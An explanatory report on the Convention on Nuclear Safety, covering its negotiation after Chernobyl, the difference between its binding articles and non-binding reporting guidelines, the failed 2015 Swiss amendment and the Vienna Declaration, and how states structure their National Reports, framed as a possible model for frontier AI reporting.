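# National reporting guidelines under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and their use as a model for frontier AI

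## The Convention on Nuclear Safety and its reporting duty

The Convention on Nuclear Safety is a treaty on the safety of land-based civil nuclear power plants. Governments adopted it in Vienna in June 1994, and it entered into force on 24 October 1996. Under the treaty, each state is responsible for regulating the plants on its own territory, and there is no technical safety standard that plants must meet. Each member, known as a Contracting Party, must apply general safety principles, report in writing on how it does so before every Review Meeting (normally every three years), and let the other parties question that report. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, organises the meetings.

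### From Chernobyl to a treaty

Two accidents helped bring about the Convention on Nuclear Safety. In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, though little radioactivity escaped. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried fallout across much of Europe. Chernobyl showed that a plant in one country could harm people in many others, who had no say in its operation.

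States first responded to Chernobyl in law by negotiating and adopting two conventions through the IAEA within six months, one on giving other countries early notice of a nuclear accident and one on helping a country that has suffered one (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2019). Both apply only after something has gone wrong, and neither covers how a state designs, staffs or inspects its reactors.

Prevention became urgent with the collapse of the Soviet bloc. Many older Soviet-designed reactors lacked basic safety features such as emergency core cooling and a structure to contain a radioactive release, according to *Nuclear Safety* (1993), a report to the US Congress by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office). Many also stood in countries with no independent or effective regulator. Foreign donors were already helping with the worst problems. The U.S. Department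 of State's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995), which recommended the treaty for ratification, presented it as a complement to that aid that would put political pressure on those governments to support their new regulators.

The German minister Klaus Töpfer proposed a nuclear safety convention at an IAEA conference in 1991, according to negotiating papers in *Status of the International Nuclear Safety Convention (INSC)* (Stoiber, 1994). Stoiber directed the international office of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and submitted the papers to the Commission. *International convention on nuclear safety*, by Jankowitsch and Flakus of the IAEA, gives the chronology. A small expert group met in December 1991, and in February 1992 the agency's Board of Governors authorised a larger one to do the preparatory work. The larger group met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994 under a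 Canadian regulator, Z. Domaratzki. Ninety experts from 45 countries attended the first meeting, and 123 from 53 countries the third. In June 1994 delegates from 84 countries adopted the text in four days, without a vote.

A choice the experts made at their second meeting, in October 1992, probably explains much of that speed. They agreed that the treaty should have an "incentive character", meaning that it would encourage states to join and help them improve, with no penalties for those that fell short. Stoiber reported that some governments had feared being "automatically in violation of the convention at the moment we sign". A strict treaty might have kept out the states whose reactors had caused the alarm. Joining required little of states with strong regulators. Heltemes (1994), another Commission official on the US delegation, concluded in the memo *Open Ended Working Group (OEWG) Meeting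 Seven on an International Nuclear Convention* that the draft would require no change to American regulations, practice or plants.

### General principles or binding standards

While the experts were still drafting, GAO staff asked officials from 24 IAEA member states, including the United States, about the main choices. Eighteen of these states together operated 87 per cent of the world's nuclear power plants. Officials from 21 states favoured a treaty of general principles and opposed international enforcement. Officials from the other three preferred binding technical standards and an international regulatory body to oversee the treaty. Those three states had no operating nuclear power plants but bordered states that did.

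The majority argued mainly that international standards could intrude on national authority or clash with national law. An official of the US Department of Energy said that reactor designs varied so much that a single detailed set of standards would be hard to apply to all of them. The United States also warned that states could settle on a "lowest common denominator", binding themselves to less than many national programmes already required. Several officials thought that a treaty with enforcement powers would discourage countries with problem reactors from joining.

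The three dissenting states wanted firm obligations and a benchmark for measuring progress. Two of them rejected the American warning outright. They said that Western countries already exceeded the proposed standards, and that a common minimum was meant to raise standards in the countries below it. Two of the three also favoured compulsory international inspections, possibly by the IAEA.

The count of 21 to three partly reflects whom GAO asked. It picked the 24 states by judgement, and 20 of them had plants running or under construction. The other four, Austria, Ireland, Italy and Portugal, had no active programme. GAO did not say which states dissented, but its description fits only members of that group of four. So three of the four states that faced risk from neighbours' plants without running any of their own wanted binding rules. Four states are far too few to generalise from, though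 the pattern is what one would expect if governments were following their interests. The three states' preference also qualifies Stoiber's remark in May 1994 that no state had been willing to accept a multilateral regulator. That may well describe where the talks ended, but not what every government had wanted a year earlier.

Some officials who rejected binding standards were willing to use international standards as benchmarks when states reviewed one another. The US delegation opposed this too, partly because it thought experience of operating reactors mattered more to a good review than standards did. GAO leaned mildly towards benchmarks, observing that the draft gave no measurable criteria for improvement and that benchmarks could help reviewers judge progress. The director of the IAEA's nuclear safety division said that opponents of nuclear power could easily call the treaty weak, and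 the deputy director considered it technically flawed unless it dealt with the reactors that people were worried about.

The final text, the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), follows the majority view. Its preamble commits the parties to fundamental safety principles rather than "detailed safety standards", and mentions international safety guidelines only as a source of guidance. On existing reactors, it partly meets the deputy director's objection. Article 6 requires a prompt safety review of every existing plant and urgent improvements where reasonably practicable. If a state cannot upgrade a plant, it should plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible. But the article sets no date, and it allows the state to consider its energy needs and the social and economic effects when deciding the timing.

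### Plants, regulators and licence holders

Sixteen of the 24 states in GAO's interviews wanted the treaty to cover more than power plants, and most often named radioactive waste disposal as an addition. Seven, including the United States, wanted power plants only, and one gave no final position. The final treaty covers only power plants, on the understanding that talks on waste would come next, and a separate convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste followed. The treaty also excludes military reactors. India had wanted them included, and declared on signing that the treaty should cover them, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation.

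Under the treaty, a "nuclear installation" is a land-based civil nuclear power plant, together with any facilities on the same site that store, handle or treat radioactive material and directly serve the plant. The definition excludes research reactors, naval reactors and enrichment plants. A plant that has stopped generating still counts until all the fuel has been permanently removed from the reactor core and stored safely, and the regulator has agreed to a decommissioning programme. New designs have raised some questions about the definition's scope. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026), the parties agreed at the April 2026 Review Meeting that they need to discuss which types of reactor it should include.

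The "regulatory body" is the authority or authorities that a state has empowered to grant licences and to regulate plants from the choice of site to decommissioning. A licence gives its holder responsibility for one or more of those stages. The "licence holder" is usually the company that runs the plant, and it has the prime responsibility for safety under Article 9. In the United Kingdom, for example, the Office for Nuclear Regulation is the nuclear safety regulator and EDF Energy Nuclear Generation holds licences for operating plants. The regulator prepared *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026) on behalf of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, and the company contributed material.

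Articles 6 to 19 set out the safety obligations. Article 6 deals with existing plants. Articles 7 to 9 require a legal framework with licensing, inspection and enforcement, a regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy, and a licence holder responsible for safety. Articles 10 to 16 cover the priority of safety, money and staff, human error, quality assurance, safety assessment, radiation protection and emergency plans. Articles 17 to 19 cover siting, design and construction, and operation. Most of these articles oblige a state to "take the appropriate steps" towards a result and let it choose the steps.

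### The report and the documents around it

Article 5 requires every party to submit a report before each Review Meeting on the measures it has taken to implement each of its obligations under the treaty. Article 20 requires the parties to meet and review these reports, and entitles each party to a reasonable opportunity to discuss the others' reports and ask for clarification. Article 21 lets the parties choose the date of their next meeting but limits the interval to three years. The State Department called this combination of report and review the treaty's central implementing mechanism.

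The parties held the first Review Meeting in April 1999 and another every three years until the COVID-19 pandemic. They did not meet in 2020, and held their eighth and ninth meetings jointly in March 2023, six years after the seventh. The tenth followed in April 2026.

Article 28 makes the IAEA the secretariat. The agency convenes and services the meetings and passes documents between the parties, but the treaty gives it no power to grade reports or inspect plants. The United States had worked to keep the role this limited. When it heard that the agency might seek to check all national reports for completeness and consistency, it drafted instructions for its delegation to object and to have the matter postponed until after the treaty entered into force.

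The treaty does not specify what a report should contain, and several governments were unhappy about this. Heltemes noted that Latin American countries in particular wanted a clearer idea of the work and expense before they committed themselves. Israel held that the treaty would not be ready for signature without a description of the reports and the review. The United States and Brazil worked out some broad principles with diplomats from about 30 missions in Vienna, and the conference attached a shortened version to its closing document, the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Final Act* (1994). Under this annex, which is expressly non-binding, a report should address each obligation separately and show how the state has met it, citing such things as laws, procedures and design criteria. If the state has not met an obligation, the report should explain what the state is doing or planning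 to do about it.

Those few lines were the forerunner of a longer text. Once the treaty was in force, the parties adopted three supporting documents under Article 22, and they can revise them by consensus. The IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) describes all three, which carry numbers from the agency's series of information circulars (INFCIRC):

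- INFCIRC/573 contains the rules of procedure and the financial rules for the meetings.
- INFCIRC/571, the review guidelines, explains how parties should examine one another's reports.
- INFCIRC/572, the reporting guidelines, suggests how to structure a National Report and what to put in it under each article. The current text is the eighth revision, the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding National Reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2025).

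The two sets of guidelines are advice, and where the reporting guidelines might seem to extend an obligation, the text of the treaty prevails.

The treaty could not take effect until 22 states had ratified it, including 17 with a reactor that had achieved criticality (a sustained chain reaction). The United States had pressed for a high threshold so that some former Soviet and developing countries would be parties from the start. By April 2026 there were 98 parties: 97 states and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Thirty-seven of them had nuclear power plants in operation, under construction or permanently shut down, and three of these (Bangladesh, Egypt and Türkiye) were building their first. The other 61 had no plants, but they must also report and may question the parties that have them. States without plants now make up most of the parties, though they were a small minority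 in GAO's interviews. Six more states had signed without ratifying. Iran, which NTI described in 2013 as the only country operating a nuclear power plant outside the Convention, was still not a party.

The 1994 compromise leaves open the practical question of how states can report on nuclear safety, and judge one another's reports, when they have not agreed on a common technical standard. A second question is whether a similar reporting duty would suit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

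## What binds a state and what is only guidance

A party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety works from several texts that differ greatly in legal force, and often only the choice of verb marks the difference. The articles of the treaty bind the party in international law. The reporting guidelines, the IAEA safety standards and a declaration that the parties adopted in 2015 do not, although all of them influence what a party writes in its National Report.

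### Duties in the treaty

The treaty's articles, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on Nuclear Safety Text*, use the verb "shall", and some of the duties they impose are plain. Under Article 7, each party "shall establish and maintain a legislative and regulatory framework" and must prohibit anyone from running a plant without a licence. Article 8 requires a regulatory body with adequate powers, skills, money and staff. Articles 5 and 24 are equally direct in requiring each party to report before each Review Meeting and to attend it. An outsider with no knowledge of reactors could check compliance with several of these duties, for example by finding out whether a country has a licensing law.

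Most of the safety articles are looser. Each one except Article 7 contains at least one requirement to take only "the appropriate steps". Article 10, for instance, requires appropriate steps to ensure that organisations in the nuclear field adopt policies giving "due priority" to safety. The treaty does not define "appropriate" or "due". In legal terms, this is closer to a duty of conduct than a duty of result. A party must make a suitable effort, and an accident at one of its plants would not by itself prove a breach.

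Article 6, on existing plants, uses an even weaker verb for its most demanding provision. If a party cannot upgrade an unsafe plant, plans to shut it down "should be implemented". When the State Department explained the treaty to the US Senate in 1995, it described a stronger duty than the text contains, writing that such a party "must implement plans" to close the plant.

A party that breaks even an article that plainly says "shall" faces no court, arbitrator or penalty. Article 29 requires only that parties consult one another at a meeting if they disagree about what the treaty means or how it applies. The treaty has no verification provisions, as NTI notes, and any party may leave on a year's notice. The articles are law in the sense that each party owes these duties to all the others, but the others' only remedy within the treaty is to raise the matter when they meet.

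The preamble calls the treaty an "incentive Convention", an idea the experts had agreed on in 1992. The State Department explained that countries could join early and apply fundamental principles while they were still building their safety institutions. It expected self-improvement and regular review by other parties to bring them all to a higher level over time. This is a prediction about how governments behave under scrutiny, and the treaty provides little besides reporting and review to bring about that improvement.

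### How the reporting guidelines limit themselves

Article 22 requires the parties to establish, by consensus, "guidelines regarding the form and structure of the reports", but it does not require any individual party to follow them. It also covers only form and structure, whereas about two-thirds of the current guidelines list content that reports could include under each article of the treaty.

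The parties dealt with this by hedging the guidelines heavily. Paragraph 1 of the text published by the IAEA states that their purpose is to give guidance on material that "may be useful to include". Paragraph 6 recognises each party's right to submit a report with the "form, length and structure it believes necessary". Paragraph 32 describes the lists as examples of issues that parties "might address, where appropriate". Under paragraph 33, the treaty text prevails over anything in the lists.

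However, paragraph 6 also states that efficient review needs reports in as similar a format as possible, and paragraph 29 asks each party to explain the main features of its report, particularly where they differ from the guidelines. A party may therefore depart from the common format, but the other parties expect it to explain the departure.

Article 5 requires each state to report on the measures it has taken to implement "each of the obligations" in the Convention, but the suggested layout is only guidance. A government that describes what it has done under every obligation complies even if it uses its own format, though its reviewers will complain. Leaving out emergency planning would breach Article 5 even if the report followed the suggested layout exactly, because Article 16 on emergency plans is one of the obligations.

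In two places the guidelines use stronger language than this status supports. Paragraph 4 provides that reports "shall illustrate" how the parties have achieved the Convention's objectives, especially a high level of safety, and cites Article 1 as authority. But Article 1 only lists the objectives and does not mention reports. Article 5 requires the parties to report the measures they have taken, not to show that the measures worked. The rule in paragraph 33 strictly applies only to the lists of issues, but paragraph 4 presumably creates no new duty either, because the parties can hardly create one through a document meant for form and structure.

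The other place is the entry on Article 6, which describes reporting as "mandatory" in a party's first National Report. The new party is to list its existing plants, summarise its safety assessments of them, identify those that need significant upgrading or cannot be upgraded, and state its position on the future of each one. The word fits because the prompt safety review under Article 6 concerns plants that already exist when a party joins, and the first report is the natural place to report on it. Article 5 already requires a report on Article 6, so "mandatory" mostly repeats the treaty, although the detailed list of contents goes beyond Article 5.

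The guidelines return to softer wording for later reports. They record that parties have developed a "practice" of treating Article 6 as a continuing obligation to assess existing plants and improve them when necessary, and they describe what later reports "typically" include. The parties have kept Article 6 relevant through this practice, without amending the treaty. Read literally, the article would matter less as a party's original plants closed.

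Guidelines are also much easier to change than the treaty, because no parliament has to ratify a revision. According to the IAEA's summary of the April 2026 meeting, the parties are preparing a coordinated editorial review of the reporting guidelines, the review guidelines and the rules of procedure. They chose to adopt the review's terms of reference by a one-month silence procedure, in which a text passes unless somebody objects.

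### The optional role of IAEA safety standards

The Convention's obligations rest "to a large extent" on principles in a 1993 IAEA publication, *The Safety of Nuclear Installations*, according to the IAEA's introductory booklet. The negotiators in effect turned much of the agency's most general safety advice into law and left the more detailed requirements and guides out of the treaty.

The IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles*, a later consolidation of the agency's basic principles, sets out the separate legal status of those standards. The principles bind the IAEA in its own operations and states in operations that the agency assists. Otherwise states may adopt them "at their own discretion", and joining the Convention does not change this.

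The reporting guidelines praise the IAEA safety standards but do not require parties to refer to them. Paragraph 20 describes the two upper tiers, the Safety Fundamentals and the Safety Requirements, as objective, transparent and technologically neutral, and as a basis for what constitutes a high level of safety. However, it says only that reference to them "could be made" in a report. A party can therefore describe its plants entirely in terms of its own national rules and still follow the guidelines. This is a weaker version of the benchmark that GAO had leaned towards in 1993. Reviewers can ask why a country's rules differ from an IAEA requirement, but the Convention does not require the country to conform.

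### The Swiss attempt at a binding rule

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Switzerland tried to put a technical objective into the treaty itself. In December 2013 it proposed adding a paragraph to Article 18, which covers design and construction. Under the proposed wording, quoted in the IAEA's summary of the conference that later considered it, plants "shall be designed and constructed" with the objectives of preventing accidents and, if one occurred, mitigating its effects and "avoiding releases of radionuclides causing long-term off-site contamination". A second sentence applied the same objectives to existing plants, to identify and implement appropriate improvements.

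The Swiss paragraph was short, but it would have been a substantial change. The existing Article 18 requires a party to take appropriate steps, while the Swiss paragraph left out that qualification and applied directly to the plants. It also covered old reactors, for which Article 6 requires only "reasonably practicable" improvements. According to the Swiss nuclear regulator (ENSI, 2015), the aim was to make new plants comply with the latest safety standards and technologies, and to base the safety of existing plants on those standards too. But the paragraph set no maximum release, acceptable accident probability or deadline for upgrades, so national regulators would still have had to decide most of what it meant in practice.

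The Convention is deliberately hard to amend. If a Review Meeting cannot reach consensus on an amendment, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can send it to a diplomatic conference. The conference must try for consensus, but failing that it can adopt the amendment by a two-thirds vote of all the parties, or roughly 52 of the 77 parties in 2015. The amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the parties, about 58, ratify it, and it binds only the parties that ratify it. At the Review Meeting of March and April 2014, a two-thirds majority voted to hold a conference on an amendment proposed by Switzerland.

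Switzerland argued that countries should apply up-to-date standards to new reactors and make improvements to those already running, as part of a culture of continuous improvement. Before the conference, Dahl reported for Reuters in *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step* that other European countries tentatively backed the proposal. The United States, Russia and Canada opposed it. Swissinfo carried a report that Washington and Moscow were on the same side of the issue despite their dispute over the crisis in Ukraine. The United States generated more nuclear power than any other country, and Russia exported the most reactors.

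The United States objected partly on practical grounds, arguing that an amendment would take years to come into force, that some parties might never ratify it, and that the dispute would distract from practical work. A senior State Department official told Dahl that the proposal was like trying to "drop a Ferrari engine into a Volkswagen", apparently meaning that a treaty built for general principles was unsuited to this kind of rule. A European diplomat said the opponents were concerned about national sovereignty. After the conference, Nasralla (2015) reported in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* that some diplomats also worried that a more punishing treaty would deter countries already reluctant to submit fully to peer review.

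Cost also mattered. In ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, Hans Wanner, the regulator's director and leader of the Swiss delegation, said that many countries feared huge bills for upgrading older plants, and that many could not have ratified the amendment for domestic political reasons. Some had also argued that an obligation to upgrade would be technically ambiguous. The fear of cost had some basis, since Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* put more than half of the world's 438 reactors at 30 years old or more.

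Ambiguity is the objection best supported by the Swiss text, which would have applied the same objectives to a 1970s reactor as to a new design without specifying how closely the older reactor had to meet them. The warning that the parties would split was accurate but somewhat circular, because the opponents' own refusal to ratify would have caused the split.

In the end Switzerland did not ask for a vote. A working group under Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna and now head of the IAEA, had met eight times since July 2014. Its participants agreed that the conference should work by consensus, which the treaty did not require and which gave every opponent a veto. But Wanner thought a vote would have been counterproductive. He said that even if Switzerland had won, many reactors would have been exempt unless the United States, China and India consented. The states ready to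 accept the amendment either had no nuclear plants or, like Switzerland, France and most other EU members, already had similar requirements in law. A binding rule would therefore have applied mainly to the countries that needed it least. Grossi warned against the same outcome, a "two tiered" regime, when he opened the conference.

### The Vienna Declaration

The conference met for a single day, on 9 February 2015, with 71 of the 77 parties present. They concluded that they could not agree on the amendment and unanimously adopted a text that Grossi had offered as an alternative, the IAEA's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015). It contains three principles:

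1. The design, siting and construction of new plants are to be consistent with preventing accidents and, should one occur, mitigating releases that cause long-term contamination off the site. Plants are also to avoid early releases, and releases large enough to require long-term protective measures.
2. Existing plants are to undergo comprehensive safety assessments, regularly and throughout their lifetime, to identify improvements that serve the same objective. "Reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements are to follow in a timely manner.
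3. When states write national rules to serve this objective, they are to consider the relevant IAEA safety standards and, where suitable, good practices such as those identified at Review Meetings.

The parties adopted these principles "to guide them, as appropriate", in pursuing the Convention's objective. The conference's summary report calls the result a political commitment, and ENSI acknowledged that the principles are not legally binding.

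Switzerland lost less in substance than the change from an amendment to a declaration suggests. Wanner pointed out that the Declaration is in some ways more specific than the amendment, which did not mention early or large releases or call for periodic assessments. Its principle on IAEA standards is also firmer than the "could be made" wording of the reporting guidelines. The clearest retreat was on old plants, to which the amendment would have applied the design objectives directly. Under the Declaration, operators and regulators should instead look for improvements and make those that are reasonably practicable. The treaty already required much of this. Article 14 requires safety assessments throughout a plant's life, and Article 6 requires reasonably practicable upgrades, but only for plants that existed when a party joined. The Declaration therefore adds an expectation of upgrading for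 plants built later.

What gave the principles some practical weight was a set of decisions about reporting. The parties agreed that:

- with immediate effect, their actions, and in particular their National Reports, should reflect the principles, with special focus on Article 18 and attention to Articles 6, 14, 17 and 19;
- each report should include an overview of measures and planned programmes for improving existing plants;
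- the 2017 Review Meeting would examine the technical criteria and standards that each party used to build the principles into its national rules;
- later meetings would keep the objectives in view and use them as a reference for peer review.

Under the Declaration, parties "should" report on how they establish and implement the principles in national regulations, although the German Federal Environment Ministry described this as a requirement. The only "shall" in these decisions concerns the agenda of the 2017 meeting. The parties have still largely done as they agreed. According to the IAEA's summary of the 2023 Review Meeting, every party operating nuclear plants except one had reflected the principles in its National Report, and that party explained in its presentation how it met them. According to the summary of the 2026 meeting, reports "confirmed continued alignment" with the principles,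 but the summary gives no count and no test of alignment. These statements are good evidence that a non-binding request can change what states report, but because the parties are describing themselves, they are much weaker evidence about the plants.

The parties also asked the IAEA's Director General to pass the Declaration to the agency's Commission on Safety Standards, so that its technical elements could be added to the standards where appropriate. Under the third principle, states should take those standards into account, so the Swiss ideas could reach national law indirectly, without a treaty amendment.

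### Who sets the technical level

Although the Swiss amendment failed, the Convention still sets some of the substance of states' obligations, so a government cannot choose its duties as it chooses its own climate target. A government that let a company run a reactor without a licence, or gave its regulator no means of enforcing one, would breach Article 7 whatever it wrote in its report. Article 18 is less absolute, but it calls for "several reliable levels and methods of protection" against a radioactive release, an approach known as defence in depth. A state that approved a design with a single barrier would struggle to call that an appropriate step.

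The convention imposes duties on states but leaves the technical standards to them. Article 15 requires parties to take appropriate steps to keep radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable and to ensure that nobody receives a dose above "prescribed national dose limits". The treaty presupposes a limit but leaves its value to each country, so two neighbours could set limits that differ by a factor of two and both comply. Article 14 similarly requires inspections and tests that check a plant against its own design and "applicable national safety requirements". Article 17 requires procedures for evaluating the hazards of a site but doesn't fix the size of flood or earthquake that a plant must withstand.

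Some states have less freedom than this implies, because other laws bind them. In July 2014, while the Swiss proposal was still under discussion, the European Union adopted a directive that, according to Bloomberg, required regulators to show how old reactors could be upgraded to limit the effects of accidents. American and Russian officials argued that imposing the same standards everywhere would be divisive. The directive gives EU members binding rules on much of what the Vienna Declaration covers. Because these rules are European law, the other parties to the Convention can ask about them but cannot enforce them.

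## Structuring a national report

The Convention on Nuclear Safety leaves most technical standards to each country, so a National Report has to explain that country's rules to foreign reviewers and show how its regulator and plants apply them. The current reporting guidelines suggest the same layout for every party, with an introduction, a summary, a chapter for each of Articles 6 to 19, and annexes for supporting detail.

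### Who writes the report

According to the IAEA's introductory booklet, the regulatory body should prepare the report and involve everyone else responsible for the safety of the plants. The guidelines mention licence holders in particular. The regulator should invite them to contribute to the text and attend the Review Meeting, because they know details of a plant's daily running that a regulator sees only through inspections.

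Countries divide the work of writing a report differently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote most of *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, completed in August 2025. The acknowledgements list more than 100 NRC specialists and 16 from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a body that the American nuclear industry founded in 1979 to promote safety at its plants. INPO's account of the industry's work is a separate part at the end. In France, the regulator, ASNR, coordinated the report, with contributions from government authorities and four operators: the power company EDF, the research bodies CEA and ILL, and the ITER fusion project. Only EDF runs plants that the Convention covers, but an annex to the guidelines invites parties to report voluntarily on other civilian reactors in the same format.

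A separate industry part makes it clear who is speaking. But a reviewer who wants to know, for example, how American companies deal with human error has to look in two places.

### Introduction and summary

The introduction should describe national policy on nuclear activities and the nuclear programme, state the country's commitment to the Convention, survey the main safety issues, and explain how the authors prepared and organised the report.

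The IAEA guidelines make the summary the main place for news since the last report, and they list 13 things it should contain. Several concern the previous review. The party should respond to each Challenge (a difficult issue or weakness) and each Suggestion (an action needed) that the other parties recorded for it, and report on anything it volunteered to do at the last meeting. Others cover new safety issues, plans for the next three years, lessons from accidents and emergency drills, and the results of peer review missions, in which foreign experts visit a regulator or plant at the host's invitation.

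The American report shows how a party can organise this follow-up. It lists the six Challenges that reviewers recorded for the United States in March 2023 and the sections that deal with each one. The first was to continue changing the Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC's system for inspecting and rating plants, and the list points to sections 2.2.1 and 6.3.2. A separate table of changes marks 2.2.1 as unchanged and 6.3.2 as updated, so a reviewer looking for progress can go straight to 6.3.2. These cross-references need careful editing, though. For the Challenge on international cooperation, the list gives section 2.3.3.5, but the table of contents stops at 2.3.3.4.

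Parties also have to follow up on issues that they share. According to the IAEA's summary of the April 2026 meeting, its president recommended at the end that the next reports describe the national situation on five of these issues, where applicable: staffing and the loss of expertise, extreme weather, the use of artificial intelligence in nuclear safety work, emergencies in extraordinary circumstances such as armed conflict, and supply chains. An IAEA brochure uses firmer wording (such issues "are to be addressed" in the next reports), but the recommendation is the better guide to what parties agreed.

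The summary can become long because it has so much to cover. The American one is 37 pages, about a quarter of the length the guidelines suggest for a whole report.

### The template for each article

After the summary, the chapters use the treaty's article numbers. Each should begin with the full text of its article and follow the article's subdivisions. This makes reports easier to compare and helps the parties attach their written questions to the right obligation on the Convention's secure website. Articles 1 to 5 need no chapters. The NRC reasons that the existence and general text of its report fulfil them.

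Within each chapter, the guidelines suggest this order:

1. a summary statement on how the party implements the article;
2. the main national laws, regulations and administrative arrangements;
3. how the regulatory body, the licence holders and any other responsible organisations put those rules into practice, and with what results;
4. the regulator's review and control activities;
5. a brief summary of changes since the last report.

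Where relevant, a party can add plans for corrective action, plans for future plants, and references to other chapters.

The American section on training reactor operators, under Article 11, contains most of these elements, though not always in this order or place.

| Element | What the American report contains |
|---|---|
| National rules | Federal regulations govern the training and licensing of reactor operators and require training programmes for nine categories of plant worker. |
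| Regulatory body | The NRC reviews the written examinations that companies draft, runs all the practical tests and decides who gets a licence. |
| Licence holders | Most companies draft their own written examinations, as they have been allowed to do since 1999. Initial training typically includes at least 200 hours on a control-room simulator, and refresher training at least 40 hours a year. |
| Other organisations | INPO manages the accreditation of training programmes. A national board can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. |
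| Regulatory control | The NRC inspects refresher training at every plant and observes the accreditation process. |
| Results | The NRC found no notable increase since 2022 in trends associated with training deficiencies and operator errors. |
| Changes | The table at the front of the report marks the section as updated. |

The entry on results is the weakest. The section gives no number or rate of operator errors, so a foreign reviewer cannot tell whether errors were rare to begin with. The simulator hours are precise, but they measure effort rather than competence. A party can fill in every part of the template and still leave reviewers with little evidence of how well its system works.

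The American report also departs from the template at the start of each chapter. The guidelines suggest following the text of the article with a statement on implementation, but the report gives an overview of the topics covered instead. For example, the overview in the chapter on human factors (how people's abilities and limits affect safety) lists subjects such as plant design, staffing and fitness for duty. Readers therefore have to infer how well the United States thinks it is doing.

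### Why the guidelines separate rules from practice

The guidelines recommend that reports clearly distinguish the requirements in national regulations from "the status of the implementation of these requirements". A country can require trained operators and still lack them. If a report mixes requirements with implementation, a country with good laws and poor enforcement can look much like one that enforces good laws well. Without a common technical standard, reviewers often cannot fault a national rule for missing an international limit, but they can ask whether the country follows its own rule.

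The guidelines also recommend describing the regulator's actions separately from those of the licence holders. An IAEA copy of the third revision already contains both recommendations in the same words. The treaty gives the company and the regulator different jobs, and a reviewer needs to know which of them found a fault, which fixed it and whether anyone independent checked the repair. A sentence such as "improvements were made to emergency procedures" gives none of this information. The company could have acted on its own initiative or only after an order from the regulator.

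Separating the regulator's activities from the licence holders' can also reveal an imbalance. The American chapter on human factors has about five pages on the NRC's review and control activities and less than one on licence holders' own programmes. INPO's part at the end of the report may make up for this, but the chapter is mostly about the regulator, although the prime responsibility for safety lies with the companies.

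### Choices for the drafter

The guidelines recommend that parties submit a stand-alone report each time, so that nobody has to go back to earlier ones. An update would be quicker to write and would let reviewers see at once what was new, but it would be hard to reconcile with Article 5, because the duty to report covers obligations where nothing has changed.

A stand-alone report repeats material from the previous one. To show what has changed, the NRC puts a table of changes, about eight pages long, at the front and marks altered text with a line in the margin. Of the table's 15 entries for the chapter on human factors, 11 record no change or only editorial changes, so someone who knows the previous report can skip most of the chapter. Repeated text can also go out of date unnoticed. The American list of plants, which cites a source from February 2023, gives November 2024 as the end of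 the operating lifetime of Unit 1 at Diablo Canyon in California. The unit was still running when the NRC finished the report nine months after that date.

Even so, a country may gain something from repeating the exercise in full. The booklet describes a first report as a comprehensive assessment of nuclear safety in the country, and later ones as a continuing self-assessment. In *The Convention on Nuclear Safety*, an anniversary article by the IAEA, Mikuláš Turner, Slovakia's contact for the Convention, says that thorough self-assessment combined with peer review helps his country find areas for improvement. An office that sent only updates would have less reason to look again at arrangements it believed were working.

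Drafters also have to decide how much to say about individual plants. The IAEA guidelines favour national data, generic analyses and overall trends, with particular problems at single plants "where appropriate". The United States counted 94 operating reactors, and a full account of each would make its report too long. But an average can hide a country's worst plant, which is the one its neighbours are most likely to care about. The guidelines allow for this in places. Measures should cover each type or generation of plant and, if necessary, specific plants, and the section on safety assessment should include significant results for individual plants. The American appendix lists every reactor's owner or operator, design type, licensed power and operating lifetime, but a reviewer can't tell from these details how safely any of them runs. A country with a single plant largely avoids the problem,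 because its national figures are also the plant's figures.

Annexes are useful for long tables of data that only some reviewers will want. The Czech regulator, SÚJB, put its assessment of operational and safety indicators for 2024 in a separate file, Annex G to *The Czech Republic National Report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2025). However, the guidelines recommend keeping all the key information in the main body and warn against annexes so large that they obscure the report's conclusions. Annexes do not count towards the suggested length, which makes it somewhat tempting to overuse them.

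A report from a party with operating plants is about 150 pages long, a figure based on experience rather than a limit. The guidelines acknowledge a tension between making a report full enough for "genuine evaluation" of each obligation and keeping it short enough to be practicable to write and review. Cross-references and links to public documents help keep the report short, but each link sends the reviewer to another document.

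The American report's introduction, summary and article chapters run to 208 pages, nearly 40 per cent over the suggested length, not counting INPO's part, 28 pages of references and the list of plants. The article chapters alone fill the suggested length, at 156 pages, or about 11 each. Most of the excess comes from the introduction and summary, much of which the guidelines request. A country with fewer reactors and a simpler regulatory system could probably cover the same topics in fewer pages.

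### Parties without nuclear power plants

Under the guidelines, parties without plants are expected to submit much shorter reports. The guidelines encourage these parties to report above all on Article 7 (the legal framework), Article 8 (the regulatory body) and Article 16 (emergency preparedness). Article 16 applies directly to them because its third paragraph requires a state without plants to prepare and test emergency plans if an accident at a nearby foreign plant would be likely to affect it.

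The guidelines also encourage reporting on Articles 9, 10 and 15, which cover the licence holder's responsibility, the priority given to safety, and radiation protection. A country with no nuclear power plants may still have hospitals, factories or research reactors that use radioactive material, and its rules for them can show how seriously it takes safety. Such a country has little to report under Articles 17 to 19, which cover siting, design and operation. Omitting those chapters is presumably consistent with Article 5, since a party cannot report measures for plants it does not have.

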